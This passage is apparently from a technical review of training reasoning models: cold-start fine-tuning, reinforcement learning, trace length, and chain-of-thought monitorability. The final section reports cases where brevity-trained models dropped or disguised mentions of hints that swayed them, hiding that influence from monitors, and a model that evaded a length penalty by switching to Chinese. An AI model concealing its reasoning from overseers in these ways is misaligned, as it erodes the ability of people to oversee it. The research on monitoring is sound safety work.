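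This is less surprising given that fine-tuning trains the model to continue where the teacher continued and stop where the teacher stopped, without rewarding either long or short responses. A model that has learned the style of long reasoning but not yet how to finish a solution may ramble past the point where o3-mini would have stopped. Further training then shortens its responses. The figures also exclude unfinished responses, so if endless loops became rarer during training, the true drop in length was larger than reported.

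Reinforcement learning then made responses much longer, as described earlier, so the two stages can push length in opposite directions while both raise accuracy.

### How length changes after a cold start

In other models, reinforcement learning after a cold start shortens responses. Chen and colleagues produced STILL-3-1.5B by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 25.6% to 33.0% on Omni-MATH, while responses to the training questions became slightly shorter.

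Chen and colleagues suggest that the model dropped redundant steps it had copied from the traces. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce even a third check of the same sum if the trace contains one. Reinforcement learning favours that check only if responses that contain it are more often correct.

Some of the decrease may come from the rise in accuracy, because the model's wrong responses on the AIME were nearly twice as long as its correct ones before this training. If the average length of each kind stayed the same, the rise in accuracy alone would lower the overall average from about 11,560 tokens to 10,880, a drop of 6%. This is probably an overestimate, because newly solved problems tend to be hard and to need long solutions. To find out whether the model dropped redundant steps, researchers would have to compare correct responses to the same questions before and after training.

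A cold start does not always lead to shorter responses later. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) fine-tuned two models to reason by writing code, then used reinforcement learning with a token limit that rose in three stages. The 4B model's responses stayed between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens even when the limit reached 32,000, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 63.5% to 88.3%. The 1.7B model's responses roughly doubled in length in the last stage. The smaller model seems to have needed the extra tokens, which fits the earlier formula in which less capable models do best with more steps.

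### How much a cold start helps

That paper also gives an example of accuracy falling before it rises. After the cold start, the 4B model averaged 48.1%, compared with 62.9% for the base model when prompted to use code. Reinforcement learning then added 29.9 points. The researchers expected the drop because the cold start was meant to teach a new format. A developer who judged the cold start by its immediate accuracy would have rejected it, and DeepSeek might have rejected R1's cold start for the same reason.

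Measuring the benefit of a cold start properly requires comparing final models trained with and without one. Pang and colleagues did this on 16 tests covering mathematics, science, programming, logic and tables. Their cold start used only the 10,000 mathematics traces, and reinforcement learning then covered all the subjects. The cold start raised average accuracy from 55.1% to 57.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 41.9% to 47.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

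Llama, the weaker model, had twice Qwen's average gain, but nearly half of that gain comes from a single test of predicting a program's output, where its accuracy rose from 23% to 61%. On the other 15 tests, Llama's average gain was 2.9 points, close to Qwen's. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that two reinforcement learning runs can differ by as much as 10 points, so gains of this size need to be confirmed with repeated runs. It also reports that training often crashes in models that have had no fine-tuning, which is a reason for a cold start even where the average gain is small.

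Limozin, Durech and colleagues found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) that many papers had underestimated fine-tuning because of software bugs. The more serious bug discarded most of each batch of examples before each model update. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3% to 54.0%. *Demystifying* used one of the affected software packages, so its fine-tuned models may also have scored lower than they should have.

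With the bugs fixed, Limozin and colleagues compared a cold start followed by reinforcement learning with methods that mix examples and rewards throughout training. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.0% with the cold start and 53.2% with the best mixed method. On a smaller set of tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.7% and 21.5%, respectively. The cold-start results are averages over three complete runs, but the mixed-method results are the scores their developers published, so the comparison is not a single controlled experiment.

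The Llama runs also illustrate the argument about training signal. After the cold start, the model began reinforcement learning with about 60% of its answers correct, while the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly. The 60% probably overstates the model's ability, because both stages used the same 46,000 problems and it had already seen a solution to each. But fine-tuning alone raised its test average to 33.9%, so the model had learned more than the answers to those problems.

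A cold start also seems to help when the task has an unfamiliar format. *ACLArena* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on search tasks without earlier fine-tuning made a model produce fewer validly formatted responses and more truncated ones. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), which trains a 3B model to recommend products, adding a cold start improved ranking quality in all four product categories, by 0.019 to 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither result is strong evidence that a cold start deepens reasoning, since a model could improve this way just by learning what a valid response looks like.

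*SPEAR* (2026) varied the share of the MATH training data used for the cold start, in steps of 10%. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on that share and used the rest for a form of reinforcement learning that also draws on a teacher's reasoning. A share of 30% gave the best final accuracy. They suggest that too much fine-tuning ties the model to its teacher's responses and makes it explore less. But a larger cold start also left fewer questions for reinforcement learning, with only a tenth of the data remaining at 90%. This could by itself explain the lower accuracy above 30%. Keeping the reinforcement learning questions fixed would separate the two effects.

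### When developers leave it out

A cold start can also do harm that reinforcement learning does not repair. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer questions about videos, with and without a cold start on the traces that Video-R1 used. The table gives accuracy on three tests of video understanding.

| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 67.1% | 54.7% |
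| Cold start only | 60.1% | 64.0% | 53.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.1% | 71.2% | 56.4% |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 61.7% | 64.3% | 53.5% |

With the cold start, the final model did worse than the original model on every test. On MVBench, reinforcement learning added 4.1 points to the original model but only 0.3 to the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning on the traces seems to have made later learning harder as well as lowering the model's starting score.

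*VideoAuto-R1* attributes the poor results of a cold start to the quality of the traces. It argues that a modern base model already knows how to format its reasoning and has most of the knowledge it needs, so a cold start can only help by improving its reasoning. It adds that good traces are expensive and that training on poor ones overwrites what the model already does well, so the researchers left the stage out. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, had much more to gain, because it solved under half of the MATH problems before it was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. It also had a far stronger teacher to imitate.

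## What a model learns from long traces, and when the training fails

A model trained on long traces may benefit from the extra tokens, from correct working, or from habits such as checking and backtracking. Comparing long traces with short ones cannot separate these effects, so some researchers have written traces with chosen features or deliberately corrupted good ones.

### Priming a model with chosen habits

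Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, began by using PPO to train two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown. The player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

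Before this training, Qwen verified, backtracked, set sub-goals and worked backwards much more often than Llama. Even Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times larger, seldom backtracked.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces that used particular combinations of them. They fine-tuned the models on these traces and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on traces with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. When the traces included all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two less common.

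Two control sets tested whether extra length was enough. One had empty chains, and the other had as many tokens as the traces with all four habits, but all of them were meaningless placeholders. Llama primed with either set ended at about 30–35% accuracy, close to its result without priming. Priming with empty chains also made Qwen stop using the habits it already had.

Llama did equally well with traces that all ended in wrong answers, so Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning habits in a trace matter more than whether its answer is correct. Countdown may make this result more likely, because a trace that never finds the solution can still consist of attempts that the model rightly rejects. In a long algebraic derivation, however, one false step can invalidate everything after it.

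The placeholder control rules out token count as the cause, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning of the same length might still have the same effect. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. They had a model rewrite mathematical web pages as questions with worked reasoning, some rich in the four habits and some with hardly any, then trained separate copies of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of each kind. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on text rich in the habits matched Qwen, while the other improved little.

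Every set of Claude's traces that taught a habit included backtracking. The priming experiments are therefore good evidence that backtracking helps, but they do not show whether verification without backtracking would have been enough.

### Damaging good traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged copies of the traces. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.2% before fine-tuning to 66.3% with the intact traces. (The paper gives an average of 56.7% for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2%.) The table shows the results with damaged traces, with the share of digits, sentences or steps affected in brackets.

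| Damage | Light | Heavier | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 64.5% (20%) | 64.2% (50%) | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 62.3% (20%) | 65.9% (50%) | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3% (33%) | 57.2% (67%) | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 62.3% (33%) | 53.5% (67%) | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted | 63.7% (33%) | 52.0% (67%) | 44.5% |

Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit without shortening the traces, which is strong evidence that the gain did not come from length. The model trained with two thirds of the steps deleted is an even clearer case, because it learned to write long but shallow reasoning. It wrote nine times as many tokens as the original model and used reflective words 45 times as often, yet it was slightly less accurate.

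Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The digit experiment is weaker evidence for the claim about content than it seems. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the original digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% untouched plus a tenth of the rest), and each other digit appears 7% of the time. The original digit is still the best prediction, and the model scored 62.0%. When every digit was random, all ten were equally likely, the text no longer contained any arithmetic to learn, and accuracy collapsed.

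Small differences in the table also mean little. Removing 20% of the sentences with reflective words did more harm than removing all of them, but this is probably chance, because the AIME has so few questions.

Traces with wrong answers gave 63.1%, only 3.2 points below correct ones. But this model already solved 84.8% of the MATH problems before fine-tuning, so it may have needed to learn only how to organise a long attempt. Results from a weaker visual model are less favourable. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on traces about diagrams, charts and geometry, then applied GRPO. Fine-tuning on wrong traces raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 40.0% to 45.2%. After GRPO, however, that model averaged 48.3%, compared with 48.8% with no cold start and 50.8% with correct traces.

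### Constructed and emergent traces

If habits are what matter, a developer might try to assemble traces that contain them. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to clarify a problem, break it down and solve it step by step, used OpenAI's o1-mini to generate reflections with corrections, and joined the pieces into one chain. They compared these constructed traces with emergent ones, which QwQ-32B-Preview generated in a single run. Each set had about 200,000 examples with correct answers to MATH questions. The table gives accuracy before and after the same reinforcement learning.

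| Benchmark | Constructed traces | Emergent traces |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2% → 52.4% | 54.1% → 59.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.9% → 2.7% | 3.5% → 4.0% |
| TheoremQA | 21.0% → 21.0% | 21.8% → 25.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.1% → 19.2% | 32.0% → 34.6% |

The emergent traces gave better results on every test. The researchers also report that reinforcement learning could not significantly improve the model trained on constructed traces. The TheoremQA results support this, but on MATH that model gained 4.2 points, close to the other model's 5.3. Most of the final gap on MATH and MMLU-Pro already existed after fine-tuning. The two sets of traces came from different teacher models, so QwQ's may simply have contained better mathematics.

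An experiment in *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* avoids this problem by drawing both fine-tuning sets from one teacher, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One set contained the teacher's ordinary correct responses. In the other, each trace joined a wrong response to a correct one with a sentence beginning "Wait" that proposed starting again. The student scored about the same after fine-tuning on either set (47.5% and 47.4%). After reinforcement learning, it reached 50.0% with the ordinary responses and 48.7% with the joined ones, the latter no better than without a cold start.

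Joined traces probably have two faults. The student learns to write the wrong solution as well as the right one, and because nothing in the text before "Wait" shows that anything has gone wrong, it learns to reconsider at a fixed point instead of when it finds an error. Naturally written reflection can also fail to help. When the same researchers chose 10,000 correct traces from a 32B teacher because they contained such reflection, the student did worse than with 10,000 chosen at random.

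Claude's Countdown traces were also written on request, and training on them worked. In Countdown, a model can easily tell when an attempt has failed by comparing the result with the target. Together with the shuffling experiment, this suggests that backtracking helps when the model does it in response to something earlier in the chain.

### Small models that get worse

Copying a long trace is harder for a small model than for a large one. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH questions. The long traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

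| Student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% |

Fine-tuning on short traces worked better for every model up to 3B parameters, while long traces worked better for every model from 7B upwards. The gap was smaller for a 1.5B model that specialises in mathematics, so the effect of size may partly reflect how much a model already knows.

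The test method may exaggerate the disadvantage of long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided greedy decoding because it makes models with long outputs repeat themselves. They sampled responses instead and still found serious harm from long traces.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned nine models, ranging from 0.5B to 14B parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 traces, accuracy fell across all model families and sizes. Gemma-3-1B kept about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. With 16,000 traces, the 14B model scored well above its original accuracy, and with 32,000 the 1.5B model scored slightly above its own. Two of the smallest models never recovered, even with all 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B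 fell from 14% to 11%, and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

The models learned to imitate reflection before they could use it effectively. On MATH problems, the share of Qwen responses with reflective language rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B models, responses with reflective language were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the extra steps gave errors more chances to accumulate. They tested this with arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations, which require no mathematical knowledge or choice of method. After fine-tuning on 8,000 long traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these problems fell by 30%, while its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The problems were the same before and after fine-tuning, so harder questions cannot explain the drop. But the fine-tuning could still have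 damaged the model's arithmetic directly, regardless of response length.

The training settings may also account for some of the harm. The run with 8,000 traces used batches of 8 examples, and the run with 128,000 used batches of 128, at the same learning rate. Smaller batches give noisier updates, so the models trained on the fewest traces also had the noisiest updates. The learning rate was five times the highest that Li, Yue and colleagues used for students of similar size. Training on 8,000 traces with batches of 128 would show how much of the harm comes from having too few examples.

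Reinforcement learning did not undo the harm. When Luo and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B parameters, the models first fine-tuned on 8,000 long traces stayed less accurate throughout training than those without this fine-tuning. Their responses also stayed longer, and the training limit of 8,192 tokens may have cut many of them off.

With 128,000 traces the outcome reversed, and all three sizes finished well above the models without a cold start. The 0.5B model was still worse than the original after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy by over 60%, to 13% above the model without a cold start. Li, Yue and colleagues measured their students straight after fine-tuning, so their table does not show which traces would better prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

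### Visual models that copy the look of reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether a cold start helps visual models. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, found that it did considerable harm, whereas *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* reports a modest benefit. The table compares final accuracy with and without fine-tuning before GRPO. The two studies used different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

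| Study | Model | GRPO only | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 32.5% | 19.8% |
| Chen, Tu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B (base) | 30.3% | 25.1% |
| *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.1% | 55.7% |

(The base-model figures are averages of the six scores that Chen, Tu and colleagues report. Their own averages, 30.7% and 25.7%, do not match those scores.)

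The instruct model scored 28.8% before any of this training, so with the cold start it ended up worse than it began. Chen, Tu and colleagues describe the result as "pseudo reasoning", hesitant and uninformative steps that imitate an expert's. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the fine-tuned versions started GRPO with a higher reward than the original model. The version fine-tuned on 10,000 examples started at about 0.20, against 0.05 for the original, and wrote the longest responses. Its reward ended at about 0.35, while the original model's reached 0.5.

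The disagreement most likely comes from the source of the traces. Chen, Tu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, so GPT-4o described each picture and R1 reasoned from the description. Another model then removed phrases that mentioned a caption. The student therefore learned to reason from details in the description that it might not be able to detect in the picture. The best traces in *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model from the student's family that processed the images directly.

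The way Chen, Tu and colleagues selected traces may have made matters worse. For the runs in the table, they used the 25,000 examples that two small visual models found hardest to predict. They excluded traces with explicit reflection and reserved those questions for reinforcement learning, so the harm in the table cannot come from copied reflection. In a separate test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 55,000 reflective traces and its average fell from 31.8% to 21.3%, but they did not follow this with reinforcement learning.

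*Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) points to a further cause that does not depend on the teacher. It notes that in one common set of visual traces, the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally, so the answer contributes under 1% of the loss. A model that reproduces the reasoning well can therefore get the answer wrong with almost no effect on training.

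Their remedy averages the loss over the reasoning and over the answer separately, and gradually halves the weight on the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{think}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}, \qquad w_t \text{ falls from } 1 \text{ to } 0.5$$

The answer has half the total weight at the start and two thirds at the end. Tests covered three visual models and two sets of questions, one on science and one on diagrams. The new loss raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points after fine-tuning, and by 0.7 to 3.5 points after GRPO.

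Much of the early gain may come from the models finishing their responses more often. This loss counts the marker that ends the reasoning as part of the answer, so it trains the model more strongly to stop reasoning and reply. After fine-tuning, LLaVA, one of the three models, gained 2.4 points on the science questions, while the share of its responses with no marked answer fell by 2.0 points. The results show how to improve a cold start, but Perek and colleagues did not run GRPO without fine-tuning first, so they did not test whether these models needed one.

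### When a high score after fine-tuning misleads

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found many cases where the model with the highest accuracy after fine-tuning was not the best after reinforcement learning. A developer therefore cannot rely on that accuracy to choose between cold starts without running reinforcement learning on each. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12B parameters, using over a million GPU hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

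The score after fine-tuning was especially misleading in two cases. Fine-tuning on only the shortest traces improved accuracy quickly, but these models gained less from reinforcement learning and finished below models trained on random traces. Eight passes over the same data gave a better score than two after fine-tuning, but a clearly worse one after reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-4B-Base, more passes raised the fine-tuning score well above the base model's, but the final score fell.

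Average accuracy doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across questions. Suppose model A always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while model B solves every question 40% of the time. Model A is more accurate, but it has nothing to learn from in GRPO because the responses in each group are either all right or all wrong. With eight responses per question, about 98% of model B's groups contain both right and wrong answers.

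Kang and colleagues therefore recommend Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 responses is correct. If a model writes $n$ responses to a question and $c$ are correct, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. With 4 correct responses out of 256, ordinary accuracy is 1.6% and Pass@64 is about 69%. In the example above, model A's Pass@64 is 50% and model B's is almost 100%.

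They checked how well each measure, taken after fine-tuning, predicted the models' ranking by accuracy after reinforcement learning. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predicted and actual rankings were identical.

| What varied between the models | Student | Ordinary accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
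| Choice of traces | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of traces | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning is informative, but it is a poor basis for choosing between close candidates. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* reports a strong correlation between scores before and after reinforcement learning, and suggests that better fine-tuning leads to a better final model. However, its main comparison covers only five kinds of trace, and the rank correlation between their scores at the two stages is 0.6. The kind that scored lowest after fine-tuning ranked third after reinforcement learning.

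The loss on held-out traces takes less compute to measure, with correlations of 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 for Mistral. It rises when a model has repeated the same examples too often, even while accuracy is still improving. It works only for comparing candidates trained on the same kind of data, because a model trained on short traces will predict long ones badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. Pass@64 also works for candidates trained on different kinds of data, but it requires at least 64 responses to every question, which takes a lot of compute when each response is long.

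The correlations for both measures come from only two models and only from mathematics. Kang and colleagues also use the best result from at least four reinforcement learning runs on each candidate, so the predictions will probably be less reliable for a developer who can do only one run.

### When a longer trace is the wrong choice

Long traces are a poor choice for a model with 3B parameters or fewer when the developer has only a few thousand of them and plans no reinforcement learning. Short traces are safer, and a mixture may be better. Li, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on one long trace for every four short ones, and it scored 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone and 40.3% for long traces alone. Llama-3.2-3B scored 35.1% with the mixture, 33.1% with short traces and 32.5% with long ones.

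If reinforcement learning will follow, Pass@64 is a better basis for rejecting long traces than a low score straight after fine-tuning.

Length is also a bad reason to prefer one correct trace over another. Feng and colleagues had a model turn each chain into a graph of steps and measured the failed-step fraction, the share of steps in abandoned branches. Among responses to the same question, a lower fraction correlated with higher accuracy in all ten models they studied, and did so more consistently than shorter length. Choosing whichever of 64 responses had the lowest fraction raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by up to 10%.

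In most of the models, responses that spent a larger share of their text reviewing earlier steps were also less often correct, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics. This is compatible with the Countdown results, because a model that never backtracks has much to gain from learning how, while frequent backtracking in a model that already does it is often a sign that the attempt is going badly.

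A developer could use the failed-step fraction to filter training data, but Feng and colleagues applied it only to finished responses. Filtering too strictly could remove the examples of recovering from a dead end that Llama needed in Countdown. To test this, a developer could fine-tune copies of the same model on traces with few, some or many abandoned steps, keeping the teacher and questions the same, and compare the copies after reinforcement learning.

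## Chain length and the ability to monitor a model's reasoning

Chain length also affects how well people can oversee a model. Developers read chains of thought, usually with the help of another model, for signs that a model intends to misbehave or that something hidden has influenced its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls this monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety because the models reason in human language. It also warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it less effective.

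A chain often contains information that the final answer leaves out. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a keyword search to find where models acknowledged hints. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them 93.0% of the time in its reasoning and never in its final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 99.3% and 79.9%. A keyword search cannot show whether a hint influenced the answer, but an overseer who saw only the answers would often not know that the model had noticed one. A model under pressure to shorten its chain may drop these acknowledgements first, since it can reach the same answer without them.

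### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The property may be a form of misbehaviour, such as deception, or something harmless, such as whether the model used a hint. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 environments in total, of three types:

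- Intervention evaluations change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell why the answer changed.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

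The usual score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Intervention evaluations need an adjustment, because a model may give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* gives the formula as

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{R}\right)\sqrt{s_0 s_1}, \qquad R = \frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1}$$

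Here $q_1$ and $q_0$ are how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint, and $d$ is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the shares of responses that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, $s_0$ when there is no hint and $s_1$ when there is a hint but the model gives a different answer. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. The hint then accounts for at least two thirds of the hinted answers given when it is present. If the monitor flags half of all the hinted answers given with the hint ($d = 0.5$), the first factor is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75, and if $s_0$ and $s_1$ are both 0.9, the score is about 0.68.

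Chance can distort this score when a hint has little effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets along with a filter for such noisy cases. *Efficient Reasoning Training* uses 60% of the responses to each question to check that the hint has an effect, and calculates the score from the other 40%.

A high score also does not prove that the written reasoning produced the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) measured attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on each part of the text as it writes. When writing the answer, model versions with higher scores drew more on the prompt and often less on the reasoning.

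### More reasoning from the same model

OpenAI found that models become easier to monitor as they reason for longer. In almost every setting, reading the chain worked much better than looking only at actions and final outputs. But results varied between tests, and monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy (adjusting an answer to please the user).

OpenAI then trained a family of models with pretraining compute spanning two orders of magnitude. A small model at high reasoning effort could come close to the capability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax". The exact size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend.

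Comparing effort settings, as OpenAI did, is better than comparing long and short chains from different questions, because a question's difficulty also affects monitorability. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability scores on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones, and on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. But OpenAI's comparison does not test what happens when training rewards a model for writing more.

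OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, where it rose in the early steps and then changed little. Later models may differ. The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report that its Astra model was less monitorable than earlier models, though that decline may be unrelated to chain length.

### What brevity penalties do to disclosure

*Efficient Reasoning Training* provides the most detailed evidence on shortening. It trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, using three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed limit of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens. The group length penalty (GLP) favours correct responses that are shorter than others in their group. L1, the target-length method mentioned earlier, used targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

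In the first test of disclosure, a user asked for help with a decision, and the model also received information about the user's views. Chains were up to 70% shorter after training, but no model's monitorability score fell by more than 0.08. Even the shortest chains began by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to it. Disclosing this kind of influence can take only a sentence, so leaving it out would barely shorten the chain.

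The second test used 150 medical exam questions with an added sentence that favoured a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues had chosen it. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with L1's 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the share of its chains that did not mention the suggestion rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the suggestion but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, which hid its influence from the monitor.

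The paper argues that the loss depends on how much training shortens a chain relative to its original length, rather than on its final length. The correlation with relative shortening was 0.68. The paper gives the example of a heavily shortened Olmo3-7B, which scored 0.49, and a Qwen3-8B, which wrote shorter chains but scored 0.83. These are different models, so their scores could differ for other reasons. The three L1 targets cannot separate the two explanations either, because relative and absolute length change together within a single model.

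Damage to the model may also explain part of the loss, since a model that reasons badly at an unfamiliar length may also explain its reasoning badly. The 512-token target lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH from 89% to 69%, whereas GLP shortened its average chain from 5,497 to 893 tokens with accuracy at 90%.

Earlier results were also mixed. *Efficient Reasoning Training* describes a study by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. It also describes a study in which Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that brevity penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks.

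By a different measure, monitorability fell modestly in a larger model. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with a brevity penalty that applied only when every response in a group was correct. A judge model then gave each chain two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether a person could follow it and one for whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The geometric mean of the two ratings fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions after 200 steps, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on the AIME.

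In one of their examples, the shortened model was asked which of ten statements about neural networks was true. It wrote that many were false and picked the right one without examining the others, so a reader could not tell why it had rejected them. This loss of explanation is less serious than hiding a bad motive, which the ratings do not measure.

### Side effects on behaviour

Brevity training did not make the models in *Efficient Reasoning Training* more sycophantic. The effect of the user's views on the answer changed by less than 0.03 in 22 of 26 comparisons and fell in the other four. But the medical suggestions had more influence on some models after training. For example, GLP raised the effect of one kind of suggestion on Olmo3-7B from about 0.25 to 0.39, while no Qwen3-8B version changed by more than 0.06.

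The monitorability score also falls when a suggestion influences the model more strongly, even if the chain discloses that influence just as often. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 10% of the time without the suggestion, and training raises the suggestion's effect from 21 to 31 percentage points. The suggestion then accounts for 76% of the suggested answers instead of 68%. If the monitor still flags 60% of those answers, the first factor in the score falls from 0.89 to 0.79. Some of the apparent loss of disclosure on the medical questions could therefore come from models being easier to sway.

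A more common side effect was inconsistency. The researchers asked each model the same question ten times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They also tested whether reading a chain helped other models predict the answer to a similar question. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are the predictors' accuracy without and with the chain, the chain's usefulness is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

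For the original Olmo3-7B, the chain raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38.4% of the possible gain. The table gives five of the 15 results.

| Model and method | Chain length | Usefulness for prediction | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | −42% | 29.8% → 29.6% | 90.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | −65% | 29.8% → 33.1% | 90.9% → 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | −75% | 32.7% → 23.0% | 89.1% → 84.9% |
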